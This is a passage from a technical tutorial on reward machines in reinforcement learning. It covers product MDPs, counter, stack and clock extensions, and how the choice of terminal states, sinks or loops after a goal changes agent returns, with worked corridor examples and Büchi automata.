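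The product has $4 \times 3 = 12$ states, and their values are easiest to find by working backwards from the delivery. In cell 3 with coffee, moving right gives a reward of 1 and finishes the task, so this state has value 1. Cell 2 with coffee is one step further away and has value $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Cell 1 with coffee has value $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

Moving left from the start changes both halves of the pair, from $\langle 2, u_0\rangle$ to $\langle 1, u_1\rangle$. The reward for this move is 0 and the new state has value 0.81, so the starting value is $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$. This equals $0.9^3$ because the best route delivers the coffee on the fourth step.

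| Cell | Value without coffee | Best move | Value with coffee | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not reachable | | 0.81 | right |
| 2 | 0.729 | left | 0.9 | right |
| 3 | 0.656 | left | 1 | right |
| 4 | 0.590 | left | not reachable | |

The agent can't be in cell 1 without coffee, because entering that cell provides it. It also can't be in cell 4 with coffee, because entering that cell completes the delivery. The four states with a terminal machine state all have value 0.

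In cell 3, the best move depends on the machine state. Without coffee, going left has value 0.656 and going right has value 0.531. With coffee, going right has value 1 and going left has value 0.81.

Any rule that assigns one fixed move to each cell has a return of 0 from the start. If the rule for cell 2 is "right", the agent never gets the coffee. If it is "left", the agent gets the coffee, comes back to cell 2 and goes left again, forever. Choosing moves at random helps a little. The best policy based only on the cell goes right with probability about 0.40 in cell 2 and 0.78 in cell 3, and has an expected return of about 0.38. An agent that also knows the machine state can nearly double that return.

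### What the product costs

The product multiplies the number of environment states by the number of machine states. In an office with 108 squares and four actions, a table of Q-values for the coffee machine needs $108 \times 2 \times 4 = 864$ entries, compared with 432 for position alone. The machine for ten separate deliveries has 59,049 states, so its table would need up to 25.5 million entries. Some entries are for pairs of environment and machine states that never occur, as in the corridor.

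The designer doesn't have to write out the product, because the learner can keep the current machine state in a variable and update it after each step. This requires the machine and the labels but not the transition probabilities. The main drawback is that learning takes more experience, since plain Q-learning learns the way to the office with coffee only from steps on which the agent has coffee. Counterfactual updates can reduce the extra experience needed.

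The agent also has to observe the machine state. If it sees only the environment state and the reward, as in Abate and colleagues' setting, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, in which part of the state is hidden. Their method estimates the hidden product from recorded episodes with a hidden Markov model algorithm, then extracts the automaton from it. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) makes a task Markovian by adding a perfect machine state to the agent's observation, and this requires reliable detectors.

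### What a finite machine cannot track

No reward machine, however many states it has, can express the task of collecting any number of coffees and then making exactly that many deliveries. In a machine with $n$ states, the $n+1$ histories in which the agent has collected $0, 1, \dots, n$ coffees cannot all lead to different states, so two of them, with $i$ and $j$ coffees, must lead to the same one. From then on, the machine responds identically to identical labels. If it rewards $i$ deliveries after $i$ coffees, it also rewards $i$ deliveries after $j$ coffees, although the task then requires $j$ deliveries.

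For the same reason, a reward machine can only distinguish histories that regular expressions can distinguish. It can still count up to a fixed limit, such as 20 coffees with 21 states.

Even this does not cover every kind of objective. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. It proves that reward machines, LTL and long-run average reward can each express a task that the other two cannot.

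### Adding counters

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds a fixed number of counters to the machine. A transition can depend on whether each counter is zero, and it can increase or decrease each counter by a constant. In the paper's example, the agent must visit a square marked A until its mark changes to B, observe B, and then visit C as many times as it visited A. The machine needs only two non-terminal states. In the first it adds 1 for each A, and in the second it subtracts 1 for each C. On the sequence A, A, A, B, C, C, C, the counter goes 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. When the counter returns to zero, the machine gives a reward of 1 and moves to a terminal state.

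With two counters, such a machine can simulate any Turing machine, so it can recognise any history that a computer program can. But the counter values become part of the product state, so Bester and colleagues limit the length of an episode to keep the product finite. No counter can then exceed the maximum number of steps times the largest increment. For a 100-step episode and increments of 1, one counter multiplies the number of states by up to 101, and two multiply it by up to 10,201.

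Once episodes have a maximum length, an ordinary reward machine could replace the counting automaton by using one state for every combination of machine state and counter values, and the product would be just as large. The counters therefore mainly make the machine easier to write and check. In one office task used by Bester and colleagues, the agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each item and delivers everything. The counting automaton needs three ordinary states for any amount of mail, while the equivalent reward machine grows with the amount, and Bester and colleagues needed complex code to generate it.

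They also report that their automaton needed less experience than reward machines on a version of the letter task. Some of that advantage probably comes from their choice to train a separate reward machine for each number of visits, when one larger machine could have covered every number up to a limit.

### Adding a stack

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to a reward machine. A stack is a list in which the machine can add and remove symbols only at the top. In the paper's main example, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and then return to the start by the same path. On the way out, the machine puts each move on the stack. On the way back, each move must be the opposite of the one on top, which the machine then removes. Arriving at the start gives a reward of 1, and a wrong move gives −1.

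A machine with one stack can express more tasks than a machine with one counter, but fewer than a machine with two. Its product state includes the whole stack, which can make the state space very large. If each step adds a symbol for one of four directions, there are up to 1.5 trillion possible stacks within 20 steps.

An agent can often do well without seeing most of the stack. In the maze, the agent can ignore the stack while it looks for the treasure, and the top symbol alone determines the right move on the way back. A policy that uses only the top symbol handles five cases (four directions and an empty stack) instead of 1.5 trillion. The machine still stores the full path, so the reward is still correct.

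This shortcut doesn't always work. Varricchione and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose stack lists the rooms it has to clean, each of which needs different supplies. A robot that sees the whole list can collect everything in one trip to the storeroom, while one that sees only the next room may have to return for each room's supplies. They give a sufficient test for whether the top $k$ symbols are enough. The test solves the product with a limit on the stack's length, then checks whether states that differ only below the top $k$ symbols have the same values and the same best actions.

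In experiments with plain Q-learning, the agent that saw only the top symbol learned the task in mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 squares. The agent that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest maze, as did an agent with a counting automaton. The counting automaton had to store the path as one large number, and updating that number took so long that many episodes probably ran out of time, which would partly explain its failure in the larger mazes.

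Varricchione and colleagues also trained some agents on sequences of four deliveries and tested them on eight. Agents that saw only the top one or two stack symbols learned to complete the longer sequences, at least when they used counterfactual updates or a hierarchical method. A table indexed by the whole stack would have had no learned values for the longer stacks.

Another experiment tested whether a neural network could learn to remember what the task required without the machine. The agent had to touch eight numbered balls, then touch two other balls in an order determined by whether each earlier number was odd or even, working back from the most recent. Varricchione and colleagues compared an agent that had the pushdown machine with two that didn't, one of which used a recurrent network, which has internal memory. On the smaller map, the recurrent agent improved considerably but didn't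 match the agent with the machine. On the larger map, only the agent with the machine consistently completed the task.

### Adding clocks

Some goals depend on how much time passes between events. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to the reward machine and lets the agent choose how long to wait before each action. In one example, a taxi has to pick up its passenger by time 14.

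Clocks could make the product infinite, because time has no upper limit. But if 14 is the largest number in any of the machine's conditions, the machine treats 15 and 50 the same way. Roy and colleagues therefore use a single value for every time above the largest number. A clock that counts whole units then has 16 values (0 to 14, and "more than 14"), and two such clocks multiply the number of states by up to 256.

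| Extra memory | Largest possible multiplier for a 20-step episode |
|---|---|
| One counter, increments of 1 | 21 |
| Two counters, increments of 1 | 441 |
| One whole-number clock, largest constant 14 | 16 |
| Stack with four symbols, one added per step, all visible | about 1.5 trillion |
| The same stack, only the top symbol visible | 5 |

Clocks that measure time continuously are harder to handle, because the product has infinitely many states and may have no optimal policy. In one example from Roy and colleagues, the agent must wait for more than zero time. The return rises toward about 11.3 as the wait shrinks, but no policy reaches that value.

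*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses a machine whose memory can grow without limit. Its goals combine measurements with deadlines, such as returning to a central region within 30 time steps of each visit to a target. A new visit can start a timer before the earlier ones have finished, so the machine keeps a list of timers. The equivalence proof still holds because the observations and the agent's choices determine the list. In practice, Bozkurt and colleagues limit the list's length and treat any timer that doesn't fit as a failure, so an agent can lose reward even on a run that meets every deadline.

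## Choosing what happens to reward once the goal is reached

The designer chooses when the reward should stop, using the formula, the machine's last transitions, or the rule that ends an episode. Forming the product MDP leaves the machine's rewards unchanged, so if the machine keeps giving reward after a delivery, the agent keeps receiving it.

### Several meanings of "achieve the goal"

Bacchus and colleagues noticed that "reward the agent for achieving $f$" is ambiguous when the process continues after $f$ is achieved. They wrote each meaning as a formula about the past, and the agent receives a reward $r$ at every step where the formula is true. The formulas use three operators. $\ominus f$ means that $f$ held on the previous step, $\blacklozenge f$ means that $f$ holds now or held at some earlier step, and $\ominus^{\le k} f$ means that $f$ held on at least one of the $k$ steps before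 this one.

| When the agent receives $r$ | Formula | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever $f$ holds | $f$ | One state, which gives $r$ for any label with $f$ and 0 otherwise |
| From the first $f$ onwards | $\blacklozenge f$ | Two states. The first $f$ gives $r$ and leads to a sink (a state with no way out) whose self-loop also gives $r$ |
| At the first $f$ only | $f \wedge \neg\ominus\blacklozenge f$ | The same two states, but the sink's self-loop gives 0 |
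| At most once every $k$ steps | $f \wedge \neg\ominus^{\le k} f$ | $k+1$ states, one "ready" and the rest a countdown. $f$ gives $r$ only in "ready", and every $f$ restarts the countdown |

The two-state process of Thiébaux and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. The agent starts in the state where a condition $p$ is false. Action $a$ makes $p$ true with probability 0.1, and action $b$ with probability 0.5. Once $p$ is true, the agent can stay, which keeps it true, or return to the first state. The goal is $p$, with $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

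If only the first $p$ counts, the agent should keep choosing $b$. The starting value $V$ satisfies $V = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9\,V$, so $V \approx 0.91$. Similar equations give the other values.

| When the agent receives 1 | Starting value | Best behaviour once $p$ is true |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever $p$ holds | 9.09 | Stay |
| From the first $p$ onwards | 9.09 | Anything |
| At the first $p$ only | 0.91 | Anything |
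| At most once every 2 steps | 2.59 | Go back and wait a step before trying again |

The first two rules have the same value, but only the first gives the agent a reason to keep $p$ true. Under the second, the reward continues even if $p$ immediately becomes false and stays false.

Under the last rule, the agent needs one more step with $p$ false after going back before it can earn another reward. Its best action on that step is $a$, because $a$ is less likely to make $p$ true too early. Then it switches to $b$.

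This happens because the formula counts from the last time $f$ held, not from the last reward. An agent that keeps $f$ true therefore receives only one reward. Bacchus and colleagues also give a formula that rewards $f$ only within $k$ steps of a step where $f$ was false, so the agent can collect up to $k$ rewards in a row before the reward stops.

Published versions of the "once every $k$ steps" rule differ. Suppose $k$ is 2 and $f$ holds on steps 2, 3 and 6.

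- The formula in the table gives a reward on steps 2 and 6.
- *Representing Rewards with PLTL* (Thiébaux, 2006) requires $\neg f$ to have held on each of the last $k$ steps. If $\ominus$ is false when there is no earlier step, as Bacchus and colleagues define it, this version gives a reward only on step 6, because step 2 has just one step before it.
- Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, translate the rule into a regular expression that requires every $f$ so far to be far enough from the one before. It gives a reward on step 2 and then never again, because the repeat on step 3 breaks the pattern for good.

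Many goals are responses to requests, and each new request should make the reward available again. If $q$ stands for a request, the formula $f \wedge \blacklozenge q$ rewards every $f$ after the first request, so one request can bring any number of rewards. Bacchus and colleagues limit this to one reward per request by adding the condition that $f$ has not held since the latest request. The reward machine needs two states, "idle" and "request outstanding". A request moves it to the second state, and when $f$ next holds, it gives the reward and returns to idle.

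They also show how to reward a fast response without relying on the discount factor. They assign the rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ to three formulas, which are satisfied by a response within one, two and three steps respectively. A response after one step satisfies all three and earns $r_1 + r_2 + r_3$, while a response after three steps satisfies only the last and earns $r_3$.

### Four endings for the corridor task

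In the four-cell corridor, with the coffee in cell 1 and the office in cell 4, the earliest possible delivery is on the fourth step. The following machines all give a reward of 1 for the delivery and differ only in what happens after that.

With a terminal state or an unrewarded sink, the delivery is the only reward, so the starting value is $\gamma^3$. If the sink gives 1 on every step, the rewards form a geometric series:

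$$\gamma^3(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{\gamma^3}{1-\gamma}.$$

A resetting loop returns the machine to $u_0$ after the delivery. The agent then needs three steps to get back to the coffee and three more to reach the office, so it can deliver every six steps:

$$\gamma^3(1 + \gamma^6 + \gamma^{12} + \dots) = \frac{\gamma^3}{1-\gamma^6}.$$

Over a run of 100 steps without discounting, the rewarded sink gives a reward of 1 on each step from 4 to 100, for a total of 97. The loop gives 1 on steps 4, 10, 16 and so on up to 100, for a total of 17.

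| Ending | Value, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Value, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Total over 100 steps, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 0.729 | 0.970 | 1 |
| Unrewarded sink | 0.729 | 0.970 | 1 |
| Sink giving 1 per step | 7.29 | 97.0 | 97 |
| Resetting loop | 1.56 | 16.6 | 17 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the loop is worth only about twice as much as a single delivery, because the second delivery adds 0.39 to the starting value and the third adds 0.21. The rewarded sink is worth nearly five times as much as the loop, even though the agent delivers only one coffee.

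In both sinks, the agent's behaviour after the delivery makes no difference to its return. Every move has value 0 in the unrewarded sink and 10 in the rewarded one (at $\gamma = 0.9$), so the policy the agent learns for this phase is arbitrary. Only the loop gives the agent a reason to go left for more coffee.

A loop can also change how the agent completes the task the first time. In one experiment by Toro Icarte and colleagues, a simulated cheetah-like robot runs back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps and receives a reward of 1,000 for each lap. The best policy they trained slows down before each end so that the robot can turn around quickly, which would only waste time if the task ended at the first arrival.

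The terminal state and the unrewarded sink have equal returns, but they differ in average reward per step, which Toro Icarte and colleagues use to compare learning methods. If the agent restarts in cell 2 after each terminal state, it averages 1/4 per step. In the unrewarded sink, its average falls towards 0 as the run gets longer. With the loop, the average approaches 1/6, because the agent has to walk back by itself. With the rewarded sink, it approaches 1. This measure is therefore useful for comparing two learners on the same machine, but not for comparing machines with different endings.

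### When a rewarded sink changes nothing

Under some conditions, a rewarded sink leads to the same behaviour before completion as a one-off reward. Take two machines that are identical up to the delivery, for which both give 1. Machine A then enters an unrewarded sink, and machine B enters a sink that gives 1 on every step. Assume that $\gamma < 1$, the run never ends, and there is no other reward.

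Let $T$ be the number of the step on which the agent completes the goal. The returns of a run under the two machines are

$$G_A = \gamma^{T-1}, \qquad G_B = \sum_{t=T}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} = \frac{\gamma^{T-1}}{1-\gamma} = \frac{G_A}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the agent never completes the goal, both returns are 0, so $G_B = G_A/(1-\gamma)$ still holds. Since the equation holds for every run, each policy's expected return under B is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times its expected return under A. Multiplying all the expected returns by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the same policies are optimal under both. The argument works from any state before completion, so the best actions there are also the same.

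A designer can cancel the scaling by setting the sink's reward to $1-\gamma$ per step instead of 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward is 0.1 per step, and its discounted sum from the time of the delivery is 1.

The two machines have the same optimal policy but may not be equally easy to learn from. In their gridworld experiments, with $\gamma = 0.9$, Toro Icarte and colleagues start every Q-value at 2. This is more than a single delivery can be worth, so the agent overestimates actions it hasn't tried and explores them. With a rewarded sink, the true values rise as high as 10, so a starting value of 2 would no longer encourage exploration in this way.

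### When it changes the agent's behaviour

The proof fails if the agent can earn any other reward. Suppose a longer corridor has an errand at each end, three steps from the start and six steps from each other. The left errand gives a reward of 1 and the right errand gives 5. If both are one-off rewards and $\gamma$ is 0.9, going right first has a return of 4.48 and going left first has 2.96. If the left errand instead leads to a sink that gives 1 per step, it is worth 10 on completion, and going left first has the higher return, 10.25 compared with 8.35.

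The designer may still think of the left errand as the minor one, because the numbers in the specification are still 1 and 5. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 0.8, the sink is worth less than 5 and the agent goes right first again.

Movement penalties have a similar effect. In the four-cell corridor, suppose each move has a penalty of 0.5 and standing still has none. The four moves needed to make a delivery have a total discounted penalty of 1.72. With a one-off reward, delivering has a return of −0.99, so the agent does better by standing still. With the rewarded sink, delivering has a return of 5.57.

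If every step, including standing still, gives a reward of −0.5, even the terminal state and the unrewarded sink lead to different behaviour. Suppose a decoration is one step from the start and breaking it also ends the episode.

| What the agent does | Return if the episode ends | Return if the cost continues in a sink |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the coffee | −0.99 | −4.27 |
| Breaks the decoration at once | −0.5 | −5 |
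| Does neither | −5 | −5 |

With terminal states, the best policy is to break the decoration on purpose, because this is the quickest way to stop the penalty. The agent delivers the coffee if the terminal states are replaced by sinks where the penalty continues, because then no policy can avoid it.

A fixed number of steps also breaks the equivalence. If the run stops after $H$ steps, a rewarded sink that the agent enters on step $T$ gives

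$$G_B = G_A \cdot \frac{1-\gamma^{H-T+1}}{1-\gamma},$$

or $H-T+1$ times $G_A$ if $\gamma = 1$. The multiplier now depends on $T$. Suppose a safe route always completes the task on step 90 of 100, and a risky route completes it on step 10 half the time and never otherwise. With a one-off reward and no discounting, the safe route is worth 1 and the risky one 0.5. With a rewarded sink, the safe route is worth 11 and the risky one 45.5. Designers can run into this case without meaning to, because training code often has a time limit.

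The last assumption was that nothing else ends the run. If each step has the same small chance of ending the run whatever the agent does, this works like extra discounting and the two machines are still equivalent. But if the agent's actions affect that chance, it matters how much reward the agent would lose if the run ended. An agent in the rewarded sink would lose future reward worth 10 if, for example, someone switched it off, while an agent in the unrewarded sink would lose none.

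### How a formula can create a rewarded sink

In Camacho and colleagues' construction, a formula can produce a rewarded sink without anyone choosing it, as the "until" formula for coffee did. The simplest case is $\Diamond f$ ("eventually $f$"), which compiles to a DFA with two states. Once $f$ has held, nothing can make the formula false again, so the machine gives $r$ forever. The machine for $\blacklozenge f$ is the same.

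*Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020) shows this machine with a reward of 1 and adds its reward to that of a second machine, which gives 2 per step for "always $b$". An agent that has achieved the first goal receives 3 per step as long as $b$ has always held. If $b$ then fails, the agent permanently loses the 2 but keeps receiving 1 per step.

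The full coffee formula of Camacho and colleagues, with the clause that makes the reward come only once, is

$$\Box\neg d \;\wedge\; \Diamond(c \wedge \Diamond o) \;\wedge\; \Box\bigl(c \rightarrow \Box(o \leftrightarrow \mathit{final})\bigr),$$

where $\mathit{final}$ is true only at the last instant of the trace. The third part is the "last instant" clause.

They also give a past-time version, which is true when the agent is at the office, has had coffee, has never stepped on a decoration, and had not had coffee on any earlier visit to the office. Let $f$ mean "at the office, having had coffee". The formula is the first-occurrence pattern $f \wedge \neg\ominus\blacklozenge f$ from Bacchus and colleagues, with the ban on decorations added.

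Both versions become false again one step after a delivery, so software that judged success by checking whether the formula currently holds would report failure from then on.

Another option is to keep $\Diamond f$ and give the reward only when the DFA moves from a non-accepting state to an accepting one. The agent is then rewarded only once for $\Diamond f$, because the formula stays true once it has been satisfied. This is less suitable for formulas that can switch between true and false. On finite traces, for example, $\Box\Diamond o$ is true whenever the agent is at the office, so the agent could earn the reward repeatedly by stepping on and off the office square.

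### Sinks in 2018, terminal states later

The two main definitions of reward machines also differ in whether they use a sink or a terminal state. Under the 2018 definition by Toro Icarte and colleagues, delivering coffee led to one unrewarded sink and breaking a decoration led to another. Their pseudocode ended an episode only if the environment reached a dead end or the episode reached its maximum length, so an agent that had delivered its coffee kept moving while the reward machine stayed in the sink.

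This doesn't change the optimal policy, but it affects learning. The learning target for the delivery is 1 plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimated value in the sink. The true value there is 0, but the learner has to discover this. Suppose every estimate starts at 2, the learning rate is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The first target for the delivery is then 2.8 instead of 1. Each full round of updates in the sink reduces its estimates by only 5%, so they take 59 rounds to fall below 0.1.

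The later definition has terminal states, so the target for the delivery is 1 from the first update. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain the change in one sentence, saying that terminal states "naturally arise in most practical applications".

The definitions also attach rewards differently. In the 2018 definition of a simple reward machine, the reward depends on the machine's states before and after the transition, not on the label. A machine that gives a reward whenever $f$ holds therefore needs two states, because a single state can have only one reward for its self-loop. Under the later definition, it needs only one.

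### Rewarding only the complete run

The designer can also let the agent decide when the run is over. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces*, consider rewards that depend on the agent's whole behaviour instead of every partial history. They reduce this to the usual setting with a few changes:

1. Add an action called *stop* and a proposition called *done*.
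2. Make *done* true when the agent takes the *stop* action, which has no other effect.
3. Allow no further actions once *done* is true.
4. Replace each reward formula $\varphi_i$ with $\mathit{done} \wedge \varphi_i$.

The agent then receives $r_i$ at most once for each formula, and only if that formula is true when it stops. In the corridor, it delivers the coffee on the fourth step and stops on the fifth, which gives a return of $0.9^4$, or about 0.66.

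Brafman and colleagues point out that when the agent is rewarded only for the complete run, it has to make as many formulas as possible true at the same time, because it gets no credit for formulas that were true earlier. Suppose one formula requires the agent to be at the office at the last instant, and another requires it to be at the coffee square then. The agent has to choose one, whereas with a reward at every step it could collect both by walking back and forth.

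The stop action suits goals such as "deliver coffee and never break a decoration", where the agent could still fail by breaking a decoration after the delivery. The agent can secure the reward by stopping right after it delivers the coffee. The stop action works badly for $\Box\neg d$ (never break a decoration) alone, because discounting makes it best for the agent to stop on its first step.

Penalties also work badly. If an agent receives the −1 reward for breaking a decoration only at the end, it can avoid the penalty by never stopping. A time limit or a large enough negative reward for each step would prevent this.

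The agent also gets no feedback until it stops. Brafman and colleagues write that the reward then comes as a "surprise", which makes good behaviour hard to find by search or learning. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) similarly says that true-or-false formulas in general often give feedback only when the agent has satisfied the whole formula. Brafman and colleagues suggested providing earlier rewards with runtime monitors, which track a formula's status during a run.

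### Rewards for provisional and permanent success

De Giacomo and colleagues developed this idea in 2020. At any point in a run, a formula has one of four statuses:

- **Temporarily true:** the history satisfies it, but some continuation does not.
- **Temporarily false:** the history does not satisfy it, but some continuation does.
- **Permanently true:** the history and all its continuations satisfy it.
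- **Permanently false:** neither the history nor any continuation satisfies it.

*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) proves that exactly one of these statuses holds at each step. The designer then chooses a reward for each status instead of one reward for the whole formula. The open-source library *An implementation of Monitoring Rewards* takes one LTLf formula and these four rewards as input.

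The formula's DFA determines all four statuses. A state is permanently true if the DFA can reach only accepting states from it, and permanently false if it can reach none. The other states are temporarily true if accepting and temporarily false if not. This is why, as De Giacomo and colleagues note, monitoring all four statuses takes no more computation than checking whether the formula is true.

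The table shows the statuses for an agent that fetches coffee, delivers it, takes one more step and then breaks a decoration.

| Formula | $\varnothing$ | $\{c\}$ | $\{o\}$ | $\varnothing$ | $\{d\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The "until" formula for coffee | temp. false | temp. false | perm. true | perm. true | perm. true |
| $\Diamond(c \wedge \Diamond o) \wedge \Box\neg d$ | temp. false | temp. false | temp. true | temp. true | perm. false |
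| $\Box\neg d$ | temp. true | temp. true | temp. true | temp. true | perm. false |

With a small reward for "temporarily true" and a penalty for "permanently false", the second formula gives the agent a reason to deliver the coffee and to avoid decorations afterwards. A machine that ends the episode at the delivery can't give the agent a reason to avoid decorations after that point.

If the whole reward is reserved for permanent success, the agent never earns it with the second and third formulas, because neither can become permanently true. The monitor marks a formula permanently true only if it holds under every continuation that the logic allows, including ones that the environment can't produce. So even if the agent delivers coffee in a building with no decorations left, the second formula is only temporarily true.

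A designer who uses monitoring also has to choose between endings. If the machine gives the chosen number at every step, a reward of 1 for "permanently true" creates a rewarded sink, and a penalty of 1 for "permanently false" continues forever, for a discounted total of −10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. To apply either only once, the designer has to end the episode or limit the reward to the step on which the status changes.

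### Testing the machine past completion

A designer can find these differences, which aren't visible in the formula alone, by continuing test traces past the first success in more than one way and adding up the later rewards. The table gives the totals for the 96 steps after the first delivery in a 100-step corridor run.

| Machine | Nothing more happens | The agent stays at the office | The agent keeps fetching and delivering |
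|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrewarded sink | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sink giving 1 per step | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Resetting loop | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 whenever the agent is at the office, having had coffee | 0 | 96 | 16 |

A test with only empty labels would detect the rewarded sink but miss the last two machines. The second continuation would also have revealed the rewarded self-loop in the machine that LSRM learned for the office tour. A fourth useful continuation breaks a rule after completion to check whether the machine still reacts.

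To cover all continuations at once, the designer can treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent picks any label, and compute the highest possible return after completion. Camacho and colleagues use the same calculation to create extra rewards that speed up learning. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the result is 0 for the terminal state and the unrewarded sink, 10 for the rewarded sink and 4.74 for the loop. If the machine has no negative rewards, a result of 0 means the agent can't earn anything more. A positive result is only an upper limit, because the environment may not allow the best sequence of labels. In the corridor, for example, the agent has to walk between the coffee and the office, so the loop is worth only 1.26 after the first delivery.

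## Goals that must hold or recur forever

Some goals, such as "never break a decoration" ($\Box\neg d$) and "keep visiting A and B", are never completed, so a reward machine can't stop the reward on completion. The designer has to decide what the total reward should measure. It could measure the number of safe steps or visits, or the probability that the agent satisfies the goal over the whole infinite run. These measures can favour different policies.

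### Paying for safety or charging for a breakage

Consider two machines for $\Box\neg d$. The first gives a reward of 1 on every safe step and enters an unrewarded sink at the first breakage. The second gives 0 on safe steps, −1 at the first breakage and 0 from then on. If the first breakage happens on step $T$, the returns are

$$G_{\text{pay}} = \frac{1-\gamma^{T-1}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad G_{\text{charge}} = -\gamma^{T-1}.$$

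| First breakage | Pay, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Charge, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Pay, 100 steps, no discounting | Charge, 100 steps, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Step 10 | 6.13 | −0.39 | 9 | −1 |
| Step 90 | 9.999 | −0.0001 | 89 | −1 |
| Never | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

With discounting and an endless run, $G_{\text{pay}} = (1 + G_{\text{charge}})/(1-\gamma)$, so the two machines rank all policies the same way as long as there is no other reward. They also share a fault: a breakage that comes late enough barely lowers the return. Suppose policy P breaks a decoration on its first step with probability 0.5 and otherwise never breaks one, while policy Q always breaks one on step 90. P satisfies the goal with probability 0.5 and Q never does. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns of P and Q are 50 and 59.1 under the first machine and −0.5 and −0.41 under the second, so both machines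 rank Q above P.

Over 100 steps without discounting, the two machines rank P and Q in opposite orders. The one-off penalty gives −0.5 for P and −1 for Q, which are the negatives of their probabilities of a breakage during the run. Rewarding each safe step gives 50 for P and 89 for Q. For a run of fixed length, the one-off penalty is therefore the better choice if the designer cares whether a breakage happens but not when.

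A third option is to give a negative reward for every step in a bad state, which needs no memory. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how this can fail, in which an agent has two routes to a goal. One always passes through a bad state for a single step. The other usually avoids bad states, but with probability $p$ the agent slips into one that it can never leave. The second route is always the right choice, because it is the only one that offers any chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state.

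Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, each step in a bad state gives a penalty of $r$, and $\gamma$ is 0.8. Let $p$ be the chance that the second route leaves the agent stuck in a bad state forever. If $p$ is 0.1, any $r$ above 0.16 makes the agent choose correctly. If $p$ is 0.3, no penalty works. The discounted penalty for being stuck forever is five times the penalty for a single bad step, so a 30% chance of it gives an expected penalty of $1.5r$, and raising $r$ only lowers the second route's value further relative to the first. A machine that penalizes only the first bad step removes this problem, because both kinds of failure then receive the same penalty. At $p = 0.3$, any $r$ above about 0.34 is then enough.

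### Büchi acceptance

A DFA accepts or rejects a trace based on the state it has reached when the trace ends, so its acceptance rule doesn't apply to infinite traces. A Büchi automaton has the same parts as a DFA, but it accepts an infinite trace if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. Some versions mark transitions instead of states as accepting.

An automaton with two states, "A next" and "B next", can encode the goal "visit A and B again and again", or $\Box\Diamond A \wedge \Box\Diamond B$. It moves to "B next" when the agent reaches A, and returns to "A next" when the agent reaches B. Only the return transition is accepting. The agent satisfies the goal exactly when the automaton takes this transition infinitely often, so an agent that stops alternating between A and B after a million rounds fails.

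Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some goals, such as $\Diamond\Box y$, "eventually reach the yellow zone and stay there". The automaton would have to recognise the arrival after which the agent never leaves, which is impossible from a finite history.

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton solves this by allowing guesses in its first part. Once it enters its second part, which contains all the accepting states, each label determines the next state. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give a three-state automaton for $\Diamond\Box y$:

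- State 0 is the initial state. The automaton can stay there or jump to state 1 at any time.
- State 1 is accepting. The automaton stays there as long as $y$ holds.
- State 2 is a sink, which the automaton enters from state 1 as soon as $y$ fails.

In the product MDP, the jump is an extra action that changes the automaton's state but not the environment's. The agent therefore learns when to jump the same way it learns when to take any other action. It can't undo a wrong guess, but as Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues point out in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it can guess differently in the next episode.

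Büchi automata with unrestricted guessing don't work in general, because the right guess can depend on future events. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) explain this in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. (Omega-regular goals are those that Büchi automata can express, including every LTL formula.) The paper also rejects an earlier approach based on deterministic Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has several pairs of conditions, and a run succeeds by meeting any one pair. The earlier approach turned each pair into a separate reward function.

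In a counterexample from Hahn and colleagues, the agent can settle in either of two cells and is certain to succeed if it stays in the first one it reaches. A reward based on one pair makes it keep trying to reach one particular cell, at the risk of entering a forbidden one. With this reward, the agent succeeds only two thirds of the time if it is equally likely to move in either direction.

*Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses several accepting sets, and a run must visit each one infinitely often. The agent can then earn a reward at A as well as at B. The automaton also records which sets the agent has yet to visit in the current round, because a policy with one fixed action per state could otherwise fail.

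Cai and colleagues also consider goals that the agent can't achieve, for example because obstacles surround B. Every policy then satisfies the formula with probability 0, so maximizing that probability gives the agent no reason even to keep visiting A. They let the agent depart from the formula for a penalty, so that it still does as much of the task as it can.

### Why rewarding each accepting visit can fail

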